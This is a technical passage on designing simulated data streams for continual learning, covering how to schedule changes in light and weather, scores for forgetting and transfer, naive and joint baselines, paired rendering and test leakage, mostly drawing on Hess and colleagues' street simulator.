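Testing whether forgetting depends on how similar two stages are requires a way to set the similarity as a number. Infinite dSprites is the best starting point for this. The second stage could use a range of orientations that overlaps the first by 75, 50 or 0 per cent, or shapes made by moving the first stage's vertices a little or a lot. The researcher would have to write some of this code, because the settings that Dziadzio and colleagues list affect similarity only indirectly. Testing position and outline separately would be wise, since they may affect forgetting differently. *CaDrift* is the better choice if the stages should differ in the rule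 for the label.

A researcher testing whether a driving model still works as night falls should use CARLA, either version 1.0 or a release before 0.10.0. Version 0.10.0 cannot move the sun and lacks the component that manages street lights. Repeating the route at constant noon would show how much of any drop in performance comes from the light and how much from the road. Groups that want to compare methods should record the drive once and share the files, the script and the version number.

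Testing whether a method lasts for hundreds of stages requires images that render quickly and a supply of new material that does not run out. With five new animals per stage, PUG: Animals would last 14 stages. Reusing the animals in new pairs would give 2,415 tasks, but most of them would contain nothing new. Rendering could also take too long, since 500 stages of 4,500 frames each, at one second per frame, would occupy a single graphics card for 625 hours. Infinite dSprites has neither problem, and CaDrift has already produced a stream of 100,000 rows with 100 different data distributions. If a method still works at the end of such a stream, a shorter one from PUG or CARLA is a sensible next test.

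## Scheduling how the data change

A schedule sets the value of each generative factor, such as light intensity, fog density or the probability that trees exist, at every moment. The generator renders the next image from those values. In the street simulator, the values stay constant for one sub-sequence and jump at the start of the next. A script for CARLA can compute new values for every frame, so its schedule can be as smooth as the researcher wants.

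The data a learner trains on can change on a different schedule from the video they come from. Hess and colleagues cut about 20,000 small pictures of objects out of each 15-minute stage, then trained the network on them for 60 passes in shuffled batches of 64, or nearly 19,000 weight updates per stage. This presented each light level as one large shuffled set, which would have erased any slow change within a stage. A researcher who wants a learner to experience gradual change has to render the change gradually and also present the data in order.

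### Kinds of change

Change is abrupt if the simulator's settings jump from one value to another, and gradual if they pass through the values in between. It is recurring if earlier settings return, as daylight does every morning. It is overlapping if data from the old and new conditions arrive together for a while.

Gradual and overlapping change are easy to confuse. Suppose a clear street becomes foggy over an hour. Under a gradual schedule, the simulator renders thin fog, then medium fog, then dense fog. Under an overlapping schedule, it renders only clear streets and dense fog, and raises the share of foggy images from 0 to 100 per cent. The average fog density can be the same at every moment, but a network trained on the overlapping stream gets no images of thin fog. Some factors allow only overlapping change because they have no intermediate values, such as whether an object is a street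 lamp or a tree.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, give a convenient formula for overlap. Their benchmark uses graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another, but the formula works for any data. At time t the stream draws from task k with probability

αₖ(t) = exp(−(t − μₖ)² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(t − μⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where μₖ is the moment at which task k peaks and σ sets the width of the overlap. For five stages that peak 15 minutes apart, σ = 5 minutes means that the share of the new stage climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in about seven minutes. With σ = 10, only about 60 per cent of the images come from the middle stage even at its peak. As σ approaches zero, the schedule becomes a staircase again.

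A schedule can also change the inputs, the label frequencies or both. The light and weather streams of Hess and colleagues mainly change the input distribution, p(x). Their class stream contains trees, then street lamps, then people, then cars, with a background class always present. This drastically changes the label frequencies, and it also changes p(x) because the classes look different.

Smaller changes in label frequency can go unnoticed. Hess and colleagues discarded any object that overlapped a neighbour by more than 20 per cent, so adding trees to a street should also remove some people and lamps from the training set.

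Two changes can easily coincide in a data stream, as they do in the one that Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built from existing image collections in *LargeMonitor*. To test whether a large vision-language model could name the kind of shift that had just happened, they labelled each transition in a ten-task stream as new classes, a new domain or corrupted images. All four "new class" transitions follow a task with corrupted images or images from a different collection, and each also returns to the original collection. The classes and the look of the images therefore change together, so a monitor that raises an alarm may be reacting to either. With a simulator, the researcher could introduce the new class and leave everything else unchanged.

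### Five light levels

In the dimming experiment of Hess and colleagues, the light falls from 76.8 to 19.2, 9.6, 2.4 and 1.2 lux, with 15 minutes at each level. The first and third steps cut the light to a quarter of its previous level, while the second and fourth cut it to half. If accuracy drops more at the third step than at the second, the proportionally larger cut in light is an obvious possible cause. Reducing the light by the same proportion at each of the four steps would have needed levels of about 76.8, 27.2, 9.6, 3.4 and 1.2 lux.

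From start to finish the light falls by a factor of 64, which is six halvings. A smooth ramp over the same 75 minutes would halve it every 12.5 minutes:

L(t) = 76.8 × 2^(−t/12.5), with t in minutes.

A researcher could also subtract the same amount of light every minute, about 1 lux. Both ramps are gradual, but they produce very different streams.

| Minute | Stages | Constant halving | Constant subtraction |
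|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| 15 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 61.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 46.6 |
| 45 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 31.4 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| 75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the light dims by the same amount each minute, its first halving takes 38 minutes and its last takes just over a minute. Readers therefore learn little from the description "gradual" unless they also have the formula.

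The formula describes only the light setting, and the image may change by a different amount. The brightest stage is slightly over-exposed, so the first step down darkens its lightest areas by less than a factor of four. Ordinary image files also store roughly the 2.2th root of the light intensity. If the simulator's files follow that convention, a 64-fold dimming makes the stored values only about 6.6 times smaller.

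Difficulty depends on the learner. The same five levels lowered an unprotected network's accuracy by about eight points, but did not lower it when Hess and colleagues replaced each pixel's value with a comparison to its neighbours. A researcher can measure difficulty by training a fresh copy of the network on each level alone and testing it there. The result applies only to that network, but it gives a baseline for the accuracy drops in the stream.

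### Stream, task cut and learner

Korte and colleagues argue that much confusion in continual learning comes from using words such as "similarity" and "change" without stating what they describe. They distinguish between the data stream, the way it is divided into tasks, and the learner trained on it. Similarity and change mean something different for each of the three.

| Property | Stream | Task cut | Learner |
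|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | everything the data cover | what one task covers | the functions the network passes through, and the past data it can use |
| Order | order of samples or batches | order of tasks | the state of the network when it meets each task |
| Similarity | distance between the data at two moments | distance between tasks, or within one | distance between the network's internal representations |
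| Change | drift over time | jumps between tasks and drift inside them | how far training moves the network |

In the dimming street example, the ratio 76.8/19.2 is a property of the stream, scoring every 15 minutes is a choice about how to divide it, and the eight-point loss is the result for one particular learner.

These distinctions affect results, as Korte and colleagues showed by training one small network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher's 1,474 weights moved along a smooth path, and the student trained at a series of points on that path with no protection against forgetting. After the last point, the researchers measured the student's error at every earlier point and averaged over five random starts.

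They first divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks. The student always received 10,000 training examples in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200. With more tasks, the student did worse on the parts of the path that differed most from the end, and better on the parts that resembled the end, even when these came much earlier. Which parts it forgot, and how much, therefore depended on the number of tasks, even though the path was the same.

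Task order had just as clear an effect. Presenting the 50 tasks in reverse reversed the profile, and a random order removed any relation between a task's place on the path and how well the student retained it. Lengthening the path, which made every part less similar to the others, raised the final error on all tasks. Korte and colleagues also let the path vary in three dimensions instead of one. This seemed to make retention harder, but they acknowledge that it also lengthened the path and changed its speed.

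The experiment has two limits that matter for rendered streams. The teacher was fixed during each task, so dividing the same change into more tasks also replaced a few large jumps with many small ones. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of task boundaries from the effect of abruptness. The input distribution also stayed the same throughout and only p(y|x) changed, whereas dimming a rendered street changes the inputs and leaves p(y|x) the same. Changing only the teacher's output layer caused more forgetting than changing its input or hidden layers, and this result may carry over better.

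On real data, how the stream is split into tasks can change which method looks best. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) split 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and trained the same model to forecast the traffic under each split. With 9-day tasks, elastic weight consolidation had the highest average error of the four methods, at 13.4, compared with 12.6 for naive training. With 44-day tasks it had the lowest, at 27.0, compared with 30.4 for naive training. Forgetting under naive training was 0.08 with 9-day tasks and 5.71 with 44-day tasks.

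Part of this comes from how Filat and colleagues measured error. They tested on a held-out tenth of each task and divided the quantity being forecast by its largest value in that task's training data, so a new cut changed both the test data and the scale of the error. This makes average errors harder to compare across cuts, but the change in ranking still matters to anyone choosing a method.

Small shifts in the boundaries between tasks can also matter. Filat and colleagues moved boundaries by up to a day and compared the resulting tasks, without training any model. By their measure, 9-day tasks were twice as sensitive to these shifts as 44-day tasks. Boundary placement matters especially when change is cyclical. If the light rises and falls every 60 minutes, 30-minute tasks that start at dawn alternate between day and night. If they start 15 minutes later, each task is half day and half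 night, and a researcher who compares them may conclude that nothing is changing.

Stream designers should publish the schedule of changes separately from the task boundaries, and report what the learner knew about each. Korte and colleagues predict that moving the boundaries should not affect accuracy if the learner never uses them, but should still affect forgetting scores, which compare one task with another. Many methods do use the boundaries. Elastic weight consolidation estimates the importance of weights at each boundary, learning without forgetting saves a copy of the network there, and replay may choose there which examples to store. With a simulator, researchers can avoid part of the problem by rendering test footage at fixed settings, such as each halving of the light, and using the same test wherever the boundaries fall.

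### Gradual change and loss of plasticity

Liu and Mou, who traced much of the loss of plasticity to abrupt switches, filled the gap between one task and the next in one of three ways. As α rises from 0 to 1:

- Input interpolation blends two versions of the same image, x = (1 − α)·x_old + α·x_new.
- Output interpolation blends the labels by way of complete uncertainty. Up to α = ½ the target is (1 − 2α)·y_old + 2α·u, where u gives every class the same probability. After that it is (2α − 1)·y_new + (2 − 2α)·u.
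- Task sampling leaves the examples alone and draws a share 1 − α of them from the old task and α from the new one.

Input and output interpolation are forms of gradual change, while task sampling is overlap.

Liu and Mou tested these on four benchmarks. In one, each task gives images new random labels for the network to memorise. With abrupt switches, a four-layer network on MNIST digits fell from 100 per cent training accuracy to chance level within 50 tasks. With output interpolation, it showed only a minor loss after about task 35 and did better than the best of four established remedies. In the second benchmark, which scrambles the pixels of handwritten characters, abrupt switches lowered test accuracy by only about 10 points over 100 tasks, and gradual change still gave the best final results. The other two used a small language model. In one, a cipher changes with each task. The model's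 score for matching the correct output fell to 20 per cent after 50 abrupt switches, while task sampling performed as well as the best remedies.

Smaller steps in α preserved performance better. When α jumped straight from 0 to 1, performance declined sharply after about 20 tasks on the random labels and about 12 on the cipher. Adding a single halfway point helped somewhat, and fifty steps of 0.02 kept performance nearly perfect.

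Output interpolation may partly reset the network before the new labels arrive, as well as making the switch gradual. At its halfway point, the network trains to give every class the same probability for every image. Task sampling has no such phase, so its success on text is better evidence that gradual change itself helps.

Liu and Mou also prove, roughly, that if the network sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss and each small change in the data moves the valley only slightly, gradient descent can follow the valley to its new bottom. They assume that the loss is smooth, that the valley curves upwards in every direction near its bottom, and that training converges after each change. They also assume that each change acts like a slight linear transformation of the weights, so that f_new(w) = f_old(Ww), with W close to the identity matrix.

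That last assumption is strong because it implies that the new valley is exactly as deep as the old one, so an equally good solution always lies nearby. Dimming a light comes close to satisfying it. If every pixel value falls by 1 per cent, the loss at weights w equals the old loss with the first layer's weights 1 per cent smaller, which is the form the theorem needs. Over-exposure and rounding would make this equality inexact. Adding a new kind of object to the street does not change the loss in this way, so the theorem offers little guidance for streams that add classes.

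None of these benchmarks uses rendered images, and a simulator could improve on them. Blending two scrambled images produces an image that no camera would record, whereas a simulator can render each intermediate state as a plausible scene. A simulator can also show the learner the same changes at several speeds, which would separate the rate of change from the amount. The CARLA dataset SHIFT already contains sequences that change at different speeds. Experiments that vary the speed should keep the number of weight updates per transition fixed, since a transition made in fifty small steps can easily involve more training than one made in a single large step.

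Gradual change does not always reduce forgetting. On a citation network with 35 tasks, Sun and colleagues widened the overlap between tasks from σ = 3 to σ = 20 batches. The average accuracy of naive training over the stream rose from 10.6 to 21.9 per cent, probably because mixed batches train the model on several tasks at once. But forgetting in a simple replay method also rose, from 37.6 to 48.0 points. This measure is the drop from a learner's best accuracy on each task, so a learner that reaches higher accuracy during the stream can show a larger drop.

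### Common errors in designing a schedule

Many schedules tie order to difficulty. In the dimming street, the darkest stage is also the last, so poor results there could come from the darkness or from the long training before it. Also running the stream from dark to bright would help separate the two causes, as would the fresh networks trained on one level each.

Testing only one task order is a related mistake. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) trained networks on three tasks using computer-drawn striped patterns whose orientation and stripe spacing they controlled. One of the later two tasks shifted the orientation and the other shifted the spacing. Forgetting was 11 percentage points higher when the orientation shift came before the spacing shift than when it came after. In a separate test with six tasks, retraining with a new random seed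 changed forgetting by only half a point, and changing the order had a significantly larger effect. The usual practice of averaging over seeds therefore does not account for the effect of order.

Bell and Lawrence also compared routes through the tasks. The route with the largest total distance between neighbouring tasks led to 5.6 points less forgetting than the shortest route, though neither differed significantly from a random one. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) similarly finds that in linear models, the order that minimises forgetting tends to place dissimilar tasks next to each other early on. A smooth ramp instead always moves to the most similar condition, so the schedule that best preserves plasticity may be a poor one for retention. A study that uses only ramps could not detect this. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*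 (2025) finds, again in a linear model, that the effect of similarity depends on whether two tasks are neighbours or far apart in the sequence. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) still describes the role of order as not fully understood.

Giving the learner the task boundaries makes the problem easier than it would be on a real road, where no signal marks the start of dusk. Hess and colleagues gave their methods this information and left the detection of shifts to later work. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that detection can matter a great deal. One of their methods monitors its loss for signs of a new task, then protects the weights that mattered for the old one. On a second citation network, it reached 55.5 per cent final accuracy when tasks switched abruptly. It reached only 22.5 per cent when all tasks stayed present in the background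 throughout, which is practically the same as naive training. Smooth streams are therefore a good test of whether a method relies on abrupt changes.

Finally, many streams never return to earlier conditions. None of the three streams of Hess and colleagues does, although winter and night recur in real cities. Recurrence can change results considerably. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) studied long streams in which data reappear in later tasks, and found that networks can accumulate knowledge over them. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023) found that networks can do so without any continual learning method, although replay still generally gave an advantage.

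Whether conditions return also affects whether a learner should remember them. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on everything seen so far with one that starts afresh on each task, giving both the same number of updates. Remembering offers a head start on a new task, but old data that conflict with the new task hold the learner back throughout that task. In the paper's analysis, the head start no longer makes up for this once a task exceeds a critical duration. Trying to retain everything assumes that the future will resemble the past. In a stream that only gets darker, a network that forgets the bright street may be adapting sensibly if the only goal is to do well on what comes next. Adding a second stage at 76.8 lux after the darkest one would take 15 more minutes of footage and would show how quickly the network recovers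 what it lost.

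## Measuring what a learner keeps, loses and can still learn

To find out what a stream did to a network, a researcher tests the network on every condition after every stage and puts the results in a table. The entry a(i, j) is the accuracy on condition j after training on stage i. Take an invented stream with three stages (clear weather, rain and night) and accuracies in per cent:

| After training on | Clear | Rain | Night |
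|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95 | 60 | 40 |
| Rain | 80 | 92 | 45 |
| Night | 70 | 75 | 90 |

Each column shows accuracy on one condition after each training stage. Accuracy on clear streets was 95 per cent right after the clear stage, 80 after the rain stage and 70 after the night stage. The diagonal (95, 92, 90) shows the network's accuracy on each condition right after it trained on that condition. The entries above the diagonal are its scores on conditions it had not trained on yet.

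### Scores from the table

Four scores summarise the table:

- Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (70 + 75 + 90) / 3 = 78.3 per cent.
- Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier stages, from the end of each stage to the end of the stream. Here it is [(70 − 95) + (75 − 92)] / 2 = −21 points. A positive value would mean that later training had helped.
- Forward transfer is the accuracy on a stage just before the network trains on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. With five equally common classes, an untrained network gets about 20 per cent, so forward transfer is [(60 − 20) + (45 − 20)] / 2 = 32.5 points.
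- Forgetting is the drop from the best earlier accuracy on a condition to the final accuracy, averaged over all stages but the last. Here it is (25 + 17) / 2 = 21 points.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the table and the first three scores. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined forgetting as the drop from the best earlier score because accuracy on an old condition can rise before it falls. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 70 per cent to 80, 60 and 50. Backward transfer is then −20 points, but forgetting is 30 points. Test scores are noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so a researcher who tests more often will usually measure more forgetting under this definition.

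Papers also differ in how they scale forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) adds a version that divides each drop by the accuracy it started from, which gives 22.4 per cent for the invented stream. *ARROW* (2026), a study of agents that learn a series of tasks, averages over every task including the last, whose drop is always zero. This averaging would reduce the 21 points to 14.

Sometimes only the name is the same. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a test made from real photographs, and *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) both report forward transfer, and neither calculates it as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did. Suppose that new networks trained only on rain or only on night would reach 94 and 93 per cent. The invented stream then has these scores:

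| Score | Source | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | accuracy before a stage, minus that of an untrained network | 32.5 |
| Forward transfer | *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* | accuracy after a stage, minus that of a network trained only on it | −2.5 |
| Forward transfer | *The CLEAR Benchmark* | mean of all entries above the diagonal | 48.3 |
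| Backward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | change since the end of each stage | −21 |
| Backward transfer | *The CLEAR Benchmark* | mean of all entries below the diagonal | 75 |

Publishing the whole table avoids the confusion because readers can calculate whichever score they want. Hess and colleagues instead plotted one accuracy per stage, measured over all the conditions so far. For the invented stream, those accuracies would be 95, 86 and 78.3. The 86 could come from 80 on clear streets and 92 in rain, which is forgetting, or from 92 on clear streets and 80 in rain, which is mostly a failure to learn the new stage.

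Accuracy is also a coarse measure. A network scores zero on trees whether it ranks "tree" second or last for every picture of a tree. In *The Gentle Collapse*, Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) calculated six scores from the probabilities that a network gives to each class. Among CIFAR-100 classes whose accuracy had fallen to 0 per cent, one of these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, still ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 across the middle half of the classes. Weighting the training examples by such scores reduced forgetting by 1.3 points compared with ordinary replay.

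Behaviour can also change while accuracy stays the same, as *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out. For instance, a network might start to miss 50 trees it used to recognise and recognise 50 others it used to miss. Testing the network on the same rendered scenes after every stage, and saving its answer for each scene, would reveal this.

### Naive and joint training as references

A final average of 78.3 per cent means little by itself. Researchers usually compare it with naive training, which continues on the newest data with no protection against forgetting, and with joint training, which uses all the stream's data at once. Suppose that a replay method produced the 78.3. Depending on the two references, it could be a failure or a success:

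| Naive | Joint | What 78.3 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 94 | The method recovered 1.3 of a possible 17 points. |
| 45 | 80 | The method recovered 33 of a possible 35 points. |
| 78 | 79 | The stream causes hardly any forgetting, and something else limits accuracy. |

Without the naive result, nobody can tell how much the method helped. Without the joint result, nobody can tell how much help was possible.

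Forgetting alone is not enough to compare learners, because a learner can forget nothing and still have low accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained learners on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Giving each task its own small network produced no forgetting but only 56 per cent final accuracy, while one network trained on the same data in shuffled order reached 83 per cent. Naive training lost 8 points per task with one pass over the data and 40 points with five. Much of that increase came from learning more in the first place. Accuracy just after each task rose from about 61 per cent to 81 per cent, while final accuracy fell only from 53 to 43 per cent.

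Joint training also shows whether the network can learn the material at all. Hess and colleagues used it to choose a network and its settings before they tested any continual learning method.

Neither reference is a strict limit. Some methods do worse than naive training, and joint training can fall behind on the current stage when old data conflict with it. Lanzillotta and colleagues still accept joint training as the standard where remembering matters for its own sake. A study of forgetting therefore needs joint training, and a study of how quickly a learner adapts also needs their other reference, a learner trained from scratch on each task.

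### Plasticity compared with a new network

A network may do badly on a new stage because it has lost plasticity or because the stage is hard. To separate the two, a researcher can train a new network from random weights on the same stage for the same number of updates. If the new network reaches 93 per cent on night scenes and the network from the stream reached 90, the difficulty of night scenes can't explain the 3-point difference.

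Dohare and colleagues used this comparison when they trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding its 100 classes five at a time. After each addition, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The first network was better early on, fell behind after about 40 classes and was 5 per cent less accurate at 100 classes. They kept the old classes in the training data, so forgetting could not explain the gap.

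Chaudhry and colleagues measure something similar called intransigence, which is the gap on the newest task between a jointly trained network and the learner. A large gap can mean that the network has lost its ability to learn, but it can also occur when a regularisation method holds the weights too firmly in place. In that case, weakening the regularisation may be enough to close the gap.

Final accuracy can also hide a difference in speed. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, compares whole learning curves. Let A be the average success rate during training on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let B be the same average for a learner trained only on that task. The score is

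(A − B) / (1 − B).

If A is 0.80 and B is 0.75, the score is 0.2, so earlier training gave the learner a fifth of the possible improvement. A negative score means earlier training slowed the learner down. *Continual World* also calls this score forward transfer.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, note that researchers have variously measured plasticity by learning speed, by performance after a fixed amount of training and by comparison with a new network. Their own measure is the share of the loss that the network removes in k updates,

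(loss before − average loss after k updates) / loss before.

A fall from 2.0 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 both score 0.75. Without division by the starting value, the first fall would look five times as large, and a network that already performed well at the start of the stage would seem unable to learn.

*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, repeats the same tasks and compares each repeat with the first presentation. Every repeat is exactly as hard as the original, but the learner can also benefit from what it remembers. An unchanged score could therefore result from good memory offsetting reduced plasticity.

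Accuracy is worth recording on both the training images and new ones, because a network can keep its ability to reduce the loss on current data while losing its ability to carry that improvement over to unseen data. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the first ability trainability and the second generalisability.

Training a new network for every stage of a long stream takes a lot of computation, so researchers also look for signs of lost plasticity inside the network. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *Plasticine*, a software package for studying plasticity loss. Its measures include the share of dormant units (those that respond far more weakly than their layer's average), the size of the gradients, and effective rank, which is roughly the number of different patterns among the units' responses. They describe accurate measurement of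 plasticity as an open question.

Such signs can be misleading, as Wang and colleagues prove with a deliberately artificial network. Its hidden units respond to 98 of the 100 possible inputs, so its effective rank is 98, almost the maximum. The new task requires an output of 0 for those 98 inputs, which the network already produces, and outputs of 1 and −1 for the other two, to which no hidden unit responds. Gradient descent therefore changes nothing and the loss never falls, whereas a wide enough network with random hidden weights can very probably remove nearly all of the loss in one step. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports that the usual signs also correlate poorly with performance on later tasks in practice. Researchers can use these signs to investigate why a network stopped learning, but should train it on a new stage to establish that it has stopped.

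### Rendering the same scene twice

A researcher could calculate all of these scores on photographs. A generator can also render one scene in clear weather and again in rain, with every tree, car and pedestrian in the same place.

Suppose a network names one object in each of 1,000 scenes and gets 900 right in clear weather and 860 in rain, a drop of 4 percentage points. If the rainy scenes are different from the clear ones, the standard error of this drop, which is the typical error due to the choice of scenes, is about 1.5 points. If they are the same scenes, and the network is right only in clear weather in 50 of them and only in rain in 10, the standard error is about 0.8 points. A researcher using different scenes would need 3.6 times as many to match it. Using the same scenes also shows which 50 the network gets wrong only in rain.

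Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule for n pairs of results Y₁ and Y₀:

Var(paired difference) = Var(unpaired difference) − (2/n) · Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if a seed that gives a good result under one condition tends to give a good result under the other. This is likely for rendered scenes, because a tree half hidden behind a lamp is hard to recognise in any weather. If the results have equal variance under both conditions and correlation ρ, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), which is tenfold at ρ = 0.9. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

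Pairing also works for entire training runs. Sharma simulated an economy of 100 households, with and without a basic income, in 44 runs that shared 22 seeds. Under one policy objective, the basic income lowered the index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95 per cent confidence interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairs and −0.097 to 0.018 when it ignored them, so only the paired interval excluded zero. A study of forgetting can pair runs by giving two methods the same stream and the same initial weights. Correlations between paired runs in Sharma's simulation ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but training on rendered images may behave differently, so researchers should report their own.

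Exact pairs are harder to get from a moving simulation. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated CARLA runs from identical starting conditions and found significant differences in the paths that vehicles and pedestrians took. Collisions and a heavily loaded computer were among the main causes. Still images are less prone to this variation, and *PUG* freezes each scene before it returns the picture. For video, a researcher can record every object's path once and replay it in each kind of weather.

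### Combining factors in a grid

Changing one factor at a time does not show what happens when factors combine. Suppose that a network has these accuracies in the four combinations of weather and time:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95 | 70 |
| Rain | 90 | 50 |

Rain alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and night alone lowers it by 25. If the losses added up, accuracy on rainy nights would be 95 − 5 − 25 = 65 per cent. It is 50 per cent, and the additional 15-point loss is an interaction, an effect that neither factor has alone. Rain lowers accuracy by 5 points during the day and by 20 at night.

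The size and even the direction of an interaction depend on the scale, so researchers should choose the scale before they run the experiment. Rain raises the network's error rate from 5 to 10 per cent, and night raises it to 30. If these effects added, the network would get 35 per cent wrong on rainy nights, and if they multiplied, it would get 60 per cent wrong. Its actual error rate of 50 per cent is worse than the first prediction and better than the second. The total loss of 45 points on rainy nights is the same on both scales, and for a driving system it probably matters more than the interaction.

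A grid also lets a study test combinations that are missing from the stream. If the stream contains rain by day and then clear nights, the network never trains on a rainy night. Testing it on all four combinations of weather and time of day after each stage shows whether it can handle rain and darkness together.

The number of images in a full grid grows quickly with the number of factors. The animal images in *PUG* form a full grid. PUG: ImageNet has 724 objects and more factors, so it varies one factor at a time and needs only 122 images per object. A full grid over the same objects and settings would contain about 6.6 billion images and take more than three years to render on the graphics cards used for the dataset. However, varying one factor at a time cannot reveal interactions between factors. A compromise is to build a full grid for two or three factors that seem likely to interact,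 or to sample combinations at random and estimate how much of the variation in accuracy comes from each factor and each pair of factors.

### Designing the test

Test scenes need random seeds that no training scene used. Hess and colleagues generated their test sequences separately for each condition. But new seeds only rearrange the same assets. The test streets contain the same seven tree models and single lamp model as the training streets. This is leakage, meaning that a learner can raise its test score by memorising something the test shares with the training data.

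One remedy is to divide the assets between training and testing, for example five trees for training and two for testing. *PUG* similarly uses different assets in the images for fine-tuning vision-language models and the images for testing them. A researcher would have to add lamps to the street simulator before testing that class properly. It is best to test with both familiar and new assets. Scenes with familiar assets show what the network has retained, and the gap between its scores on familiar and new assets shows how far its performance depends on particular assets. With only seven trees, the choice of the two for testing can affect the result, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with other divisions.

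The factor values used for testing need to be chosen with the same care. In one *PUG* experiment, a network trained on animals against 50 backgrounds got more than 99 per cent of its training images right, but only 80 per cent of images with the other 14 backgrounds. Accuracy fell considerably further when the network was trained on 30 backgrounds and tested on the other 34. Showing a few of the animals against all the backgrounds during training made the results worse, whereas showing at least ten animals in every texture improved the results for texture. Testing on unseen values is therefore different from testing on new combinations of familiar values, and a good study reports both. For the dimming street, a researcher could test at 4.8 lux, which lies between two training levels, and at 0.6 lux, which is darker than all of them.

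Results also vary between runs. Hess and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and at the middle light level the accuracy of naive training varied by about 2.6 points on either side of the average. With that much noise, a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence. Dohare and colleagues averaged their image experiments over 30 runs. Generating the stream again with a new seed measures more of the variation than retraining on one recorded stream with new initial weights.

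Finally, a comparison is fair only if the learners have similar resources. If joint training restarts at each of five equal stages and makes 60 passes over all the data so far, it makes three times as many updates as naive training with 60 passes per stage. Hess and colleagues gave generative replay twice as many passes as the other methods because it took longer to converge. That is reasonable for testing what each method can achieve, but not for testing which makes the best use of a fixed budget. Giving every learner the same number of updates, as Lanzillotta and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem, because some updates can require much more computation than others. On one set of tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured 11 seconds of training for the naive network and 179 for elastic weight consolidation. Researchers should therefore report training time and the number of stored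 images along with the number of updates.

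## Results for models trained on one stage after another

In 2021, Hess and colleagues published the first training results from their simulated street. The task was easy. The network had to name the object at the center of a small picture cropped from the video. The simulator's labels gave the position for each crop, so the network did not have to find the object itself. A method that fails at this task is unlikely to work on a harder one, such as outlining every object in a full frame.

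### Three streams from one street

One stream introduced the object classes in turn, a second lowered the light through five levels, and a third changed the weather from clear to rain, snow, fog and overcast. Each 15-minute stage supplied about 20,000 pictures, which the researchers resized to 64 by 64 pixels. Their network had only four convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns. They ran each experiment five times and, after each stage, tested the network on all the conditions it had been trained on so far.

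They compared naive and joint training with six methods:

- Learning without forgetting, synaptic intelligence and elastic weight consolidation are regularisation methods.
- Gradient episodic memory stores old examples and uses them as a check. If an update would raise the error on those examples, the method alters the update until it no longer does.
- Plain replay stored 200 pictures per stage, at most 4 per cent of the data, and filled each training batch with equal shares from every stage so far.
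- Generative replay used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and to generate new ones.

Joint training showed that the network could in principle solve all three streams. How well the other methods worked depended on what changed. When new classes arrived, regularisation helped somewhat and generative replay prevented almost all the forgetting. When the weather changed, all the regularisation methods did clearly worse than naive training, and generative replay began to do poorly too. Regularisation also did worse than naive training as the light dimmed. Gradient episodic memory showed the same pattern as the regularisation methods, even though it had stored examples. Only plain replay came close to joint training. The results appear as curves without a table of scores, so the rankings are easier to cite than the size of the gaps.

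Protection against forgetting can be worse than none, probably because new weather doesn't change the labels. Continued training therefore preserves much of the earlier skill anyway, and a penalty on change mostly slows the learning of the new weather. Learning without forgetting also trains the network to repeat its old answers on the new pictures, and those answers may be wrong if the network has never trained on rain. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for two of the three methods, synaptic intelligence and learning without forgetting, because their results hardly changed when Hess and colleagues varied the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100. *MILE* (2026) reports a similar drawback on real driving images that pass from clear days through fog, rain and snow to night, where elastic weight consolidation forgot less than naive training but learned the new conditions less well.

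The good result for plain replay warrants some caution because the streams were short. By the last stage, the memory had to represent only three or four earlier stages, with 200 pictures for each. The methods and the network are also old, so the scores are not a good guide to current systems.

### Removing the effect of dimmer light

Hess and colleagues did publish exact figures for the dimming stream. They repeated naive training on pictures transformed to reduce the effect of light intensity. The table gives the percentage accuracy after each stage on all the light levels up to that point.

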